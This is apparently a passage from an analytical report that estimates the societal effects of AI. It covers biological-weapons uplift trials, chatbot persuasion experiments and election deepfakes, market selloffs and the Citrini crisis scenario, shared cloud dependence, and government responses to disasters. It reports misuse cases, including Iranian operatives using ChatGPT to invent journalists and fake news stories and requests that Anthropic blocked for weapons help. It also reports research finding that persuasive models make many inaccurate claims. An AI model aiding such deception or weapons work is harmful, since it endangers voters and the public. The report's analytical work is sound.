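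The need for hands-on skill is much less of a barrier to people who already have it. In LabBench, a one-sentence hint was enough to show that the agents had knowledge they had failed to use. A trained biologist could supply that hint, which a novice usually couldn't do. A well-funded group could also hire someone with the missing skill.

Even a small improvement matters for such people. If an expert's chance at each of five steps rises from 80% to 90%, the chance of completing them all rises from 33% to 59%. In the earlier example, doubling a novice's chances at every step added less than eight percentage points. A trial of novices alone could therefore miss much of the total risk. These figures don't show which group adds more to that risk, because there are far fewer experts than novices, and fewer still who want to kill at random.

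In September 2026 Anthropic published a report on attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* describes scientists who used the models "to develop biological weapons". The account on enikos.gr more cautiously says that Anthropic blocked requests from people who may have wanted to use pathogens as weapons, some of whom apparently worked in state laboratories. Such requests show that skilled people are interested in AI's help, but not that they made anything with it. In October, Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* found no public evidence that an AI agent had started a weapons project itself, bought materials for one or released a pathogen.

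### What evidence would settle it

A larger trial with current models would provide the most useful evidence. If 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, researchers would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times the size of the first trial, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. METR (2026) says the main obstacle is finding people who can run such a study well, since the first one took a team of four more than a year. The models in a trial that long may be out of date again by the time it finishes, so smaller trials that researchers can repeat quickly may be more useful.

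Studies should include trained biologists and small teams as well as novices. The biologists and teams should attempt a project of connected steps with harmless materials, and some of them should also use design tools. If they did no better with 2026 models than with the internet, that would be strong evidence for the sceptics. If AI made them much more likely to finish, novices' lack of hands-on skill would be little reason for reassurance.

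Controls need testing as well. Independent researchers could place harmless test orders with DNA suppliers to measure how many the suppliers catch. Governments could let outside experts see the unpublished results behind the companies' thresholds, without making dangerous details public. Laboratory trials can show how much AI changes the chance that an attempted attack succeeds, but estimates of how many people will try have to come from intelligence and police work.

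## How to estimate the political effect of AI persuasion

Using AI to change votes requires no laboratory or rare materials, and campaigns already try it openly. Researchers can measure persuasion directly by asking people what they think before and after they talk to a chatbot. It is harder to use that result to estimate the effect on a whole country, where most people never have such a conversation.

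In his 2021 survey of narrow AI, Ngo distinguished "AI propaganda", meaning attempts to influence many people slightly, from "mind-hacking", meaning stronger methods aimed at chosen individuals, such as a politician whose support a lobby needs. He expected quick action against mind-hacking because its main targets would be powerful people. He thought propaganda would be harder to restrict, though it would probably affect each person less.

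The effect of propaganda is roughly the average change per person multiplied by the number of people reached. This calculation doesn't work for mind-hacking. In a parliament with a one-vote majority, deceiving or blackmailing one member may be enough to change the result of a vote, and we can't estimate how likely that is from a survey average. Flooding public debate with invented people and fabricated recordings can do harm without changing anyone's opinion of a candidate, because people may lose track of what happened or of what their neighbours think.

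### What the experiments found

*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reviews two large studies of political conversations with chatbots, one published in *Nature* and the other in *Science* in December 2025. Before the 2024 election, more than 2,300 Americans in the *Nature* study exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by two to three points on a scale from 0 to 100, and about a third of the change remained a month later. In a similar experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, the change was more than ten points, perhaps because fewer people had firm views on the proposal.

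These AI persuasion effects are measured in points on an opinion scale, so they can't be compared directly with the effect of political advertising, which Vargiu and Nai put at less than one percentage point of vote choice. The AI effects look large by comparison, but someone whose support for Harris rises from 20 to 23 on the scale will still vote for Trump.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) examined what makes a chatbot persuasive by testing 19 models on nearly 77,000 British adults and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy, discussed it with a model for about nine minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The models moved opinions by 9.4 points on average. Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

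Tailoring the argument to the person added less than one point, which is some evidence against the fear that AI will find each voter's secret weakness. We can infer little from this about blackmail, or about a chatbot that someone has confided in for a year. Extra training for persuasion mattered more. A small open-weight model became about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o once a second model picked the most promising of its draft replies. Restricting the leading models would therefore not stop a determined campaign from using persuasive AI.

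*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared AI with skilled debaters, including four world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
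|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In a separate test, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence. AI's effect in the political conversations fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

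AI seems to beat human debaters mainly because it can make many claims quickly. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. When limited to human speed and length, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and only tied with the coached debaters.

Some of those claims are false. In the 2025 study, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, almost 30% were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. Telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. People can't be relied on to notice these errors. In the 2026 experiments, inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and people who had heard more falsehoods were hardly more likely to think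 their conversation partner had lied.

Studies differ on whether conversation makes AI more persuasive. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interactive nor tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The much larger *Science* study found that conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. The larger study deserves more weight, but how much conversation helps probably depends on the model and its instructions.

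### Why a strong effect may not change an election

To get from an experiment to an election, we need to know how many people have the conversation and how much of its effect survives until they vote:

votes changed = voters × share reached × share of those who switch × share of the effect that lasts

Suppose AI reaches 10% of 10 million voters, persuades 2% of them to switch sides, and a third of the effect lasts until the vote. Then about 6,700 people, or 0.07% of all voters, vote differently. Each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so they could reverse a lead of about 13,300 votes. These inputs favor a large effect, because they treat a two-point shift on an opinion scale as 2% of people switching sides.

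| Case | Reached | Switch | Effect that lasts | Votes changed in 10 million | Lead it could reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative case | 10% | 2% | One third | 6,700 | 0.13 points |
| More persuasive AI | 10% | 5% | One third | 16,700 | 0.33 points |
| Conversations just before the vote | 10% | 2% | All | 20,000 | 0.4 points |
| Wider reach | 50% | 2% | One third | 33,300 | 0.67 points |
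| All three changes | 50% | 5% | All | 250,000 | 5 points |

Very few national elections are close enough for the effect in the illustrative case to change the result. In 2020 Joe Biden won Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin by a combined total of just under 43,000 votes, and without those states he would have tied with Trump in the Electoral College. Reversing all three results would have taken about 21,500 Biden voters switching to Trump, divided among the states according to their margins. At the rates in the illustrative case, AI would have switched about 7,800 of the three states' 11.7 million voters. A campaign could have switched enough by reaching 28% of voters instead of 10%, provided its opponent did nothing similar. If the campaign reached 10% and its opponent reached 8% with an equally good model, the net effect would be four-fifths smaller than in the illustrative case.

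AI could change reach more than any other input. The share of the effect that lasts can only triple, from a third to all of it, and party loyalty limits how many people will switch. Reach could grow from almost nobody to most of the electorate, but only if people choose to take part. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants in the *Nature* study agreed to a conversation knowing that the AI would try to persuade them. The 2026 study paid people about £12 an hour, or £2.80 for a typical 14-minute conversation. At the illustrative rates, that is £420 per vote changed. The computing would cost much less, so cheaper AI would barely lower the cost per vote.

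Campaigns can now use AI to hold text-message conversations with voters, but most voters can ignore them. The companies whose chatbots people already use can reach voters much more easily. *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (Xinhua, 2026) cites a survey of US voters in which one in five planned to use AI to look into a race on their ballot, and twice as many had already received election details through an AI search summary. The left-wing group Run for Something has a tool that tracks AI models' answers about candidates and recommends ways to change them.

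If 20% of 10 million voters consulted a slanted chatbot just before an election and 2% of them switched, 40,000 votes would change. This estimate is probably too high, because a quick question would persuade fewer people than a 14-minute argument, and only 1% of people surveyed called AI their most credible source on elections. But a developer, or someone who could secretly influence its model, would not have to persuade anyone to start the conversation.

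### Slovakia and Romania

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election of September 2023, a fabricated audio recording spread on social media. In it, voices resembling those of Michal Šimečka, leader of the pro-Western party Progressive Slovakia, and a well-known journalist discussed how to rig the vote. Both denied it, and fact-checkers found signs that it was made with AI. The recording appeared during the silence the law requires before polling day, when news organisations found it hard to respond. Robert Fico's party, Smer, then beat Progressive Slovakia by five percentage points.

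A deepfake (a realistic fabricated recording or image of a real person) probably did not decide this election, although many people have since said it did. To produce a five-point gap by itself, the recording would have had to move 2.5% of all voters from one party to the other. If 10% of voters had heard it, a quarter of them would have had to switch, which is more than the share who supported Progressive Slovakia in the first place. The recording could have decided the election if it had reached a much larger audience, but nobody has shown how many people heard it or changed their vote because of it.

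The political shock in Romania was clearly large. Călin Georgescu, an ultranationalist whom few people had expected to do well, came first in the opening round of the presidential election in November 2024 with about 23% of the vote. The Constitutional Court annulled the result on 6 December, and annulling an election is one of the emergency measures that make a shock large.

AI's part in it is much less clear. The court mentioned the non-transparent use of digital technologies and AI, along with undeclared campaign money. But the intelligence documents that the government released mainly described coordinated TikTok accounts and paid influencers, neither of which requires a language model. Romanian journalists later reported that a mainstream party had paid for an influencer campaign that ended up helping Georgescu. TikTok's recommendation system, which helped his videos spread, is also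 a form of AI. Counting it would make AI an important cause, but such systems have been around for years, and people seem to have exploited this one without much help from newer AI.

The Romanian vote also shows that tiny effects can occasionally matter. The top two candidates were due to advance to a runoff, and only about 2,700 votes out of more than nine million separated second place from third. If about 1,400 people had switched from the second-place candidate to the third, the third would have qualified instead.

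### The US midterms of 2026

Early fears about AI in American elections centred on deception. In January 2024, a political consultant arranged automated calls that used a clone of Biden's voice to discourage people from voting in New Hampshire's primary. Within days, the Federal Communications Commission banned AI-generated voices in such calls (Tuquero, 2024, *'Not the AI election'*). Biden won easily, even though supporters had to write in his name.

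By 2026 AI was a campaign issue, and campaigns were using it openly. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, estimates that campaigns and their allies spent at least $187 million on ads made with AI, according to KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). The project's figure for the 2024 election cycle was $50,000, though it admits that AI is hard to detect. More than 90% of the 2026 money supported Republicans, many of whom lost.

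Analysts quoted by KPBS think the ads didn't sway voters, partly because many were absurd. One showed the Michigan Democrat Abdul El-Sayed and his allies hiding in a Trojan horse. The analysts may be right, but this is only their opinion. Election results alone can't confirm it, because candidates who expect to lose may spend more on attack ads, and 2026 may have been a bad year for Republicans for other reasons. A campaign could measure an ad's effect by showing it in randomly chosen districts and comparing the votes there with those in other districts.

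Some of the more realistic ads used a candidate's real words. The Republican Party's Senate campaign arm released an AI-generated video of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for Senate in Texas (Reuters, *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns*, 2026). It shows him reading his own years-old social media posts beside a tiny AI label (The American Prospect, 2026). A viewer could correctly learn what Talarico once wrote but be misled about how he said it.

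The best evidence of flooding comes from abroad. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in October it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write almost 100 fabricated news stories, which some legitimate outlets published. The evidence of AI's involvement is good because OpenAI, like Anthropic in its reports on hackers, could see how people used its model. Nobody knows how many voters read or believed the stories.

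None of these cases shows AI changing a national result. The targets of deepfakes sometimes win anyway. In 2025 Andrew Cuomo briefly posted a deepfake attacking Zohran Mamdani (Route Fifty's *AI’s elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025)). Mamdani later became mayor of New York. But researchers have rarely measured whether a fabricated recording changed any votes, so these cases are better evidence against a huge effect than against an effect of a few thousand votes.

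### Cloned voices and faces

Fabricated voices and faces have clearer victims outside elections. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of the company's finance chief and several colleagues. The deepfakes overcame the employee's suspicion, so the evidence that AI caused the outcome is much stronger than in Slovakia.

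It would take about 400 thefts of that size to reach the $10 billion threshold for breaches, which is also reasonable for fraud. Impersonating a boss or supplier is an old crime, and Americans reported about $2.8 billion in losses from the email version to the FBI in 2024, mostly without a cloned face. To add $10 billion in a year, cloning would have to push annual losses to more than four times that level. A company can prevent much of this fraud by calling back on a number it already has before it pays. Families are easier to catch off guard when they hear what sounds like their child asking for money, and victims often can't tell whether a voice was cloned, so there is no reliable total.

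People can use the same tools for a crude version of mind-hacking. In 2025 someone used AI to impersonate US Secretary of State Marco Rubio in messages to three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress. Officials said the attempts failed and weren't very sophisticated. Ngo was probably right that powerful people would be well defended, but an impostor needs to fool only one of them, perhaps in a crisis when there is no time to verify the message.

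### Whether distrust does more damage

Some people think the worst harm will come from general distrust rather than from any particular false belief. Once anyone can fabricate a recording, a politician can dismiss a genuine one as AI-generated, as Jewish Exponent's *When Seeing Isn’t Believing* argues. In August 2024 Trump did roughly that when he claimed a real photograph of a crowd at a Harris rally was fake.

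Distrust can do a lot of harm because it can lead people to reject far more genuine material than false material. Suppose 5 of every 100 political clips that people see are fabrications, and that warnings about deepfakes make them reject an extra tenth of all clips, without getting better at telling which are false. For every extra fabrication they reject, they also reject 19 genuine clips. Software may not help them much, since Ahmed reports that most of the chatbots he and his colleagues tested could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had created the material themselves.

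In experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, the political scientists Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno found that falsely calling a scandal misinformation helped politicians when the scandal was reported in text, but mostly not when people could see it on video. Better deepfakes may have made people less trusting of video since then.

Suspicion of deepfakes can also matter during a crisis. At the end of 2018, Gabon's government released a video of President Ali Bongo, who had been ill for months. Some of his opponents called it a deepfake, and a week later soldiers attempted a coup, citing his speech as a sign that he was unfit to govern. Later analysis found no sign of AI manipulation. The soldiers' complaint was about his health, so the rumour can't fully explain the coup attempt, but the doubts about the video show that a country can face this suspicion even when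 no deepfake has been used.

Distrust plausibly does more damage than false beliefs, but nobody has measured how much of it comes from AI. Trust in governments and news organisations was falling in many countries long before chatbots. The danger is probably greatest just after a close vote, when the losing side has to accept the count. During the 2025 elections, Utah's lieutenant governor warned voters about an AI-generated image of false results that appeared before the polls had closed. Paper ballots that both sides can recount are a better defence against such images than teaching voters to spot fakes, because they don't require anyone to trust what is on a screen.

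## How a shock spreads through markets and shared systems

People's reactions to AI can do more damage than AI does directly. Investors who expect AI to ruin an industry sell its shares long before it loses customers, and people who fear for their jobs spend less while they still have them. A fall in share prices isn't a large shock by itself, because the offices, factories and workers are still there. It becomes one if it raises unemployment by five percentage points, so we need to estimate how much unemployment would rise after such a fall.

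### When investors reprice an industry

A share is worth whatever investors think the company will pay out in future. If payouts grow at a steady rate, the usual formula is

price = d / (r − g)

where d is next year's payout per share, r is the yearly return investors want and g is the growth they expect. With a payout of $5, a required return of 9% and expected growth of 5%, the share is worth $125. If a new AI product makes investors expect growth of 3% instead, it is worth $83. The company has lost a third of its value without losing a single customer.

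At the end of January 2026, Anthropic released plug-ins that let its Claude Cowork agent do specialised office work, including legal work. On 3 February, investors sold shares in software and data companies heavily. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal information, lost about 16% of its market value in a day, and software, financial and investment firms together lost roughly $285 billion. The plug-ins had been out for only a few days, so nobody could yet have seen their effect on sales.

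Stocks fell again on 23 February, the day after the investment research firm Citrini Research published a fictional account of an AI crisis in 2028. IBM dropped nearly 13% and the investment firm KKR lost 9%, according to Linas's *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis*. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggests that this was the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction. Anthropic had also just described how Claude could update programs in COBOL, an old language that many IBM customers depend on, which probably also contributed to IBM's fall.

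Investors' selling did not cause a wider crisis in 2026. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, went on to reach a record on 6 October, and national layoffs stayed low. Investors may still be right about what AI will do to software companies by 2030.

A fall in share prices like this leads to many job losses only if it makes companies or their lenders change what they do. A software company with steady profits can ignore its share price for years, but one that needs new loans may have to cut staff if lenders lose confidence. The fall won't lead to many job losses if lenders are patient, or if customers spend what they save on software elsewhere.

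### The Citrini scenario

Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026) calls itself "a scenario, not a prediction". It is written as a memo from June 2028, when US unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 has fallen 38% from its October 2026 peak. In the scenario, companies replace office workers with AI, and the displaced workers spend less. Companies that sell to consumers then lose revenue, so to cut costs they buy more AI and lay off more people.

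Spending falls sharply because the people losing their jobs are well paid. Citrini Research says the top 10% of earners account for more than half of US consumer spending, and it assumes that a 2% fall in white-collar employment cuts discretionary spending by 3–4%. Software companies then default on private loans, some of which life insurers hold, and investors begin to doubt the $13 trillion mortgage market. Tax receipts fall 12% below forecast just as more people need help.

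How far such a loop goes depends on how much spending each round of cuts removes. If spending first falls by D, and every dollar of lost spending leads to layoffs that remove another k dollars, then

total fall = D / (1 − k)

If each fall causes another half as large (k = 0.5), the total fall is twice the first one. The scenario describes a loop with "no natural brake", which would require each fall to be at least as large as the one before it (k of at least 1).

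Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, replied that somebody receives the saved wages. It argued that companies and their owners will reinvest the extra profits, distribute them, pay tax on them or spend them (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*). Lower prices would also leave customers with more to spend on other things. The scenario works only if labour income collapses and the owners of capital spend nothing.

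The scenario's own figures partly support this reply. In one example, a company cuts its yearly spending on staff from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million. Half of the $30 million in lost wages therefore goes to AI suppliers, and the other half becomes profit. If the displaced workers cut their spending by 60% of their lost pay, the suppliers and owners would have to spend $18 million of their gains for total spending to recover fully. The scenario claims that the money never circulates, yet its largest technology companies are still putting $150–200 billion a quarter into data centres. However, some of that pays for chips made in Taiwan and South Korea, so demand within the United States could still fall.

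Citadel also expects a shortage of computing power to slow the loop. If companies tried to automate everything at once, computing would become more expensive until people were cheaper for some tasks. This effect is weaker if chip supply keeps up, and it matters little where AI costs a tiny fraction of a salary. Citadel also reported that advertised jobs for software engineers had risen 11% in a year, which is better evidence, at least against the idea that the collapse had already begun.

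Even if total spending holds up, workers may not benefit. Lichtenberg describes the "Engels' pause" of the late 18th and early 19th centuries, when British output per person grew but wages stagnated. A repeat could cause a lot of political anger without a collapse in demand.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) explains why companies might keep automating even if they could all see demand falling. Each company keeps everything it saves on wages, but rivals bear most of the loss when its former workers stop buying. If ten equal companies share a market, each bears perhaps a tenth of the lost sales it causes. Companies wouldn't keep a promise to hold back, because each does better by automating no matter what the others do. The paper's remedy is a tax on automation. This explains well why companies wouldn't stop by themselves, but it doesn't show how large the loss of demand would be.

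In the model in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), a crisis requires a strong feedback loop, rapid adoption and spending concentrated among high earners, all at the same time. If adoption is rapid and governments do nothing, consumption falls by 5–12%, compared with 5% in the crisis of 2007–09. But this fall is spread over ten years, so even 12% is only about 1.3% a year, which gives governments and workers much more time to respond than they had in 2008.

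Interest rate cuts and government payments raise spending in general, including on work that AI can't do. Citrini Research argues that cutting rates wouldn't help, because cheap loans can't make a product manager on $180,000 a year competitive with an AI agent that costs $200 a month. That reasoning applies to the manager's old job but not to work that AI can't do. Weak demand combined with plentiful output also tends to lower inflation, which makes it safer for a central bank to cut rates and for a government to borrow.

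The US government might also be able to afford to replace the spending lost through layoffs. If six million people lost their jobs and each spent $60,000 less a year, the lost spending would total $360 billion a year, or a little over 1% of US output. By comparison, Congress approved about $2.2 trillion in one relief law in March 2020.

But late 2026 would be a bad time to need such a rescue. According to Realtid's *IMF*, 14 of 33 major central banks have raised rates since the second quarter, mostly while energy prices were pushing up inflation. 耿 and 刘 (2026) report in *IMF呼吁采取行动防范三大金融稳定风险* that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) sees limited room for economic support. A collapse in demand would lower inflation and create some room for support, but less if a war were keeping oil expensive.

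The scenario places some of its events in late 2026, so we can already check a few of them.

| | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| US job openings | Fell below 5.5 million, down 15% in a year | Rose unexpectedly in October |
| Interest rates | Began to fall as bond investors expected weaker spending | Traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates in December |
| AI companies' shares | Held up while other companies weakened | Led the market down |

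These misses count against the scenario's timetable more than its mechanism, which could start later. More seriously, the scenario's best AI systems are "substantially smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2028. Such systems would no longer be below human level, so the scenario is weak evidence that less capable systems could cause the same spiral. They could do so only if the people who receive the money saved on wages left most of it unspent, displaced workers found little new work, and governments failed to make up for the lost spending.

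### If the investment stops

Share prices did fall sharply in November 2026, because investors feared that AI wouldn't earn enough. That is nearly the opposite of the Citrini scenario, in which AI succeeds so well that workers at the companies using it lose their incomes.

Four of the largest US technology companies plan to spend about $720–740 billion this year, mostly on data centres and chips (Sterling, *Bubble or Boom*, 2026). They are increasingly borrowing to do it. The Bank of England estimates that these "hyperscalers", the companies with the biggest data centres, will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as last year (Dow Jones, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). Their debts and other commitments now exceed $4 trillion (World Journal, *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫*).

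Some AI investment returns to the investor as sales revenue. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer that promises to buy $20 billion of its chips. If the developer runs out of money, the chipmaker loses both its investment and a customer. The IMF examined 14 such deals since 2023. They involved about $300 billion in shares and $650 billion in debt, in exchange for $1.4 trillion in promised future revenue (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026, *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*).

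Between 6 October and 20 November, the S&P 500 lost more than 11%, or roughly $8 trillion. Troise and Veiga (2026), in *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued*, mention doubts about whether AI companies' spending was justified and election victories for candidates who wanted to slow data centre construction. A leadership crisis at the chipmaker Nvidia made the fall worse. When Nvidia reinstated its chief executive on 23 November, the index regained about $3 trillion in a day (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *'Doesn't answer the big questions'*). AI's abilities changed little over that weekend, so prices must depend heavily on confidence in a few companies and people.

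By 1 December the S&P 500 was worth about 17 times its companies' expected profits, the lowest multiple since 2023, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026). The Bank of England still thought shares looked "stretched" on some measures. Both can be true because the expected profits include what investors hope to earn from AI. If those profits don't arrive, shares will have been more expensive than they appeared.

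We estimate that a bust would raise US unemployment by roughly one percentage point. If the $730 billion of investment halved, US spending would fall by at most $365 billion, since part of the money buys foreign chips. Households usually cut their yearly spending by around three cents for each dollar of share wealth they lose, so an $8 trillion loss would remove about another $240 billion. Together, these cuts equal nearly 2% of US output. Unemployment typically rises by about half a point for each 1% of lost output, which gives the one-point estimate. Even if knock-on effects doubled the rise, it would be well below the five-point threshold for a large shock.

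After the dot-com bust, US unemployment rose from 3.9% at the end of 2000 to 6.3% in mid-2003. This was a serious rise, but it was only about half of what the threshold requires and took longer than two years. The 2008 crisis was much worse because banks and households had borrowed heavily against houses, and lenders who lost money stopped lending to everyone else.

Debt is therefore the link to watch. In October 2025 the IMF's chief economist thought an AI crash needn't spread to the financial system, because companies had paid for the boom mainly with their own capital. The IMF is now more worried. Realtid reports that hedge funds' share positions and loans for buying shares have grown from 10% to about 15% of advanced economies' output since 2024. In July the hedge fund Situational Awareness had to sell AI investments after losses on borrowed money. Forced sales push prices down, which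 can force other borrowers to sell.

The November fall has so far had limited effects on other markets, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. In the IMF's simulated crisis, described in MyJoyOnline's *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*, the banking system as a whole stayed well protected, but banks with 22% of global banking assets came out weak. If those banks also turned out to have lent heavily to data centres, my one-point estimate would be far too low. It would be about right if losses fell mainly on shareholders and on companies with large profits from other businesses.

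An investment bust would be a shock caused by what people expected of AI, and it could happen even if AI never replaced a worker, or while AI was still improving. The IMF sees growing evidence that AI may need less investment than companies planned. If so, better and cheaper models could ruin the owners of expensive data centres. A bust would not prove that AI is dangerous or useless. Railways and fibre-optic cables remained useful after many of their investors lost their money.

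### When everyone depends on the same few providers

Banks, hospitals and shops increasingly rent computing from the same few cloud companies, and many are starting to use the same AI models. Sharing a provider can make them fail together, even if it doesn't make failures more common. Suppose 100 banks each have a 1% chance of a serious outage in a given month. If each runs its own system, about one bank fails in an average month, and there is almost no chance that even ten fail together. If all 100 use one provider with the same 1% chance of failing, the average is still one, but all 100 fail at once in about one month out of 100.

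A large provider is often more reliable than a bank's own computers, so each bank may be right to switch. If the provider has a 0.2% chance of failing each month, the average bank has a fifth as many outages as before. But once the banks all rely on it, the country faces a nationwide outage about once every 40 years, which was very unlikely when each bank ran its own computers. Each bank has little reason to consider that risk when deciding whether to switch.

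The Bank of England thinks recent failures at Microsoft's and Google's cloud services show why financial firms shouldn't rely on one supplier of critical software (Milliken and Seers, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*). The IMF also worries about reliance on a few critical providers, especially as attackers get faster. In more than 70% of the cases it counted in 2026, software makers had almost no time to fix a flaw before someone exploited it, up 20 percentage points from a year earlier (MyJoyOnline). October's PHP flaws and the ConnectWise compromise showed that one piece of code or one supplier can expose many organisations.

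Shared models could also lead firms to make the same decision at the same time. In April 2025 the Bank of England warned that firms using similar AI models might take similar positions in the market and all sell in a crisis, much as trading programs amplified the flash crash. For that to happen, the models would have to control large trades with little human approval. In the Bank's 2024 survey of financial firms, only 2% of AI uses involved fully autonomous decisions. This suggests the danger was still small then, but the survey predates most of today's agents, so the figure may be out of date.

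The IMF warns that a major attack on a financial institution or critical service could damage confidence, with effects that spread quickly through markets. Most customers will wait if they can't use their cards for an afternoon, but if they start to think their savings are gone, they may withdraw money from healthy banks too. Deposit insurance, emergency central bank loans and reliable backup records make such withdrawals much less likely.

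Most shared failures end too soon to cause a large shock. Providers often repair faults within hours, well short of the three-day threshold for essential services, although some customers took days to recover from the CrowdStrike outage. The danger depends on how many essential services rely on a provider, how long it would take to restore them, and whether they have a substitute that works in the meantime. The substitute has to be separate from the system that failed, so a bank that can switch between two AI models gains little if both run in the same cloud.

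When an AI system fails, staff who can do the work by hand are often the best substitute, but a company that automates their work may lose them. If a hospital's AI booking system fails while the hospital still employs booking clerks, they can take appointments on paper. A few years after the clerks have left, the same fault could close the hospital's clinics until the provider fixes it. Keeping enough trained people to run a basic service by hand costs money every year, so a competitor that doesn't keep them will look more efficient until the system fails.

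## How to forecast whether a government will act

The number of deaths in a disaster is a poor guide to how a government will respond, so a forecast of the response to an AI shock has to consider other factors too. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed almost 3,000 people and led the United States to create a new government department and fight two wars. Covid-19 killed more than a million Americans, yet five years later the country had made only modest changes to its rules on risky virus research.

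### How an event leads to a law

In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon argued that laws change when three conditions are met at once: people in government recognise a problem, somebody has a proposal ready, and the politics are favourable. The politics depend on who holds power, what interest groups want and the public mood. Kingdon called this a window of opportunity for advocates, as DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) explain in *During Disaster*.

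Statistics can draw attention to a problem, but Kingdon thought they often weren't enough without a crisis or some other push, which he called a focusing event. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) defines the term more narrowly, in a way researchers can test. By this definition, a focusing event is sudden, fairly rare, and either harmful or a sign of harm to come. The harm falls mainly on one place or group, and the public learns of the event at almost the same time as officials.

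Birkland calls these "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention they will get. Attention depends on more than the amount of harm. In DeLeo and colleagues' statistical model of disease outbreaks, about eight extra human cases of bird flu were associated with a 32% increase in mentions of new diseases in Congress, while about 685 extra cases of SARS were associated with a 16% increase.

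Attention often doesn't lead to a law, either. School shootings dominate the news but rarely change US policy, partly because each side uses the attention to promote its own explanation. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) found that interest groups often try to widen or contain an issue after such an event. An AI company whose product had contributed to a disaster would have a strong reason to try to contain the issue.

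### Questions to ask about a shock

These ideas suggest five questions:

1. Was the shock sudden and visible?
2. Is AI plainly the cause?
3. Is there someone to hold responsible?
4. Is a proposal ready?
5. Who pays for it?

A proposal has to be ready because attention usually fades before anyone can write a complicated law from scratch. How much people would lose also matters, because opposition grows as they work it out.

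The table applies the same questions to past shocks, with the actual cause in place of AI.

| Shock | Sudden and visible? | Cause agreed? | Someone responsible? | Proposal ready? | Who paid? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exxon Valdez oil spill, 1989 | Yes | Yes | Exxon | Yes, stuck in Congress | Mostly the oil industry | New law in 17 months |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Sudden, with little visible damage | Yes | Operator and regulator | Partly | Utilities and their customers | Stricter rules, no ban |
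| 11 September 2001 | Yes | Yes | Al-Qaeda | Yes, in part | Taxpayers and air passengers | Major new law in 45 days |
| Covid-19, lost income | Fast and visible | Yes | Not needed | Existing benefits and loans | Taxpayers, later | $2 trillion within weeks |
| Covid-19, risky virus research | Fast and visible | No | Disputed | Partly | Researchers | Little for five years |
| Chinese imports, from the 1990s | No | Not for years | Disputed | A small aid programme | Taxpayers, then importers and consumers | Little help, then tariffs |

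The Exxon Valdez is the clearest success for this method. Anger at the visible damage ended a 14-year deadlock in Congress over how to regulate oil spill clean-ups, according to a summary of Birkland's book. But the questions partly come from studying disasters like these, so they would fit this table fairly well even if they were bad at forecasting. A fairer test would apply the questions to new disasters before governments respond.

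### Three Mile Island and 11 September

On 28 March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Little radiation escaped, and nobody has shown that the accident killed anyone. The US regulator stopped issuing operating licences for about a year and demanded better training, control rooms and emergency plans. American utilities then ordered no new reactors for almost three decades.

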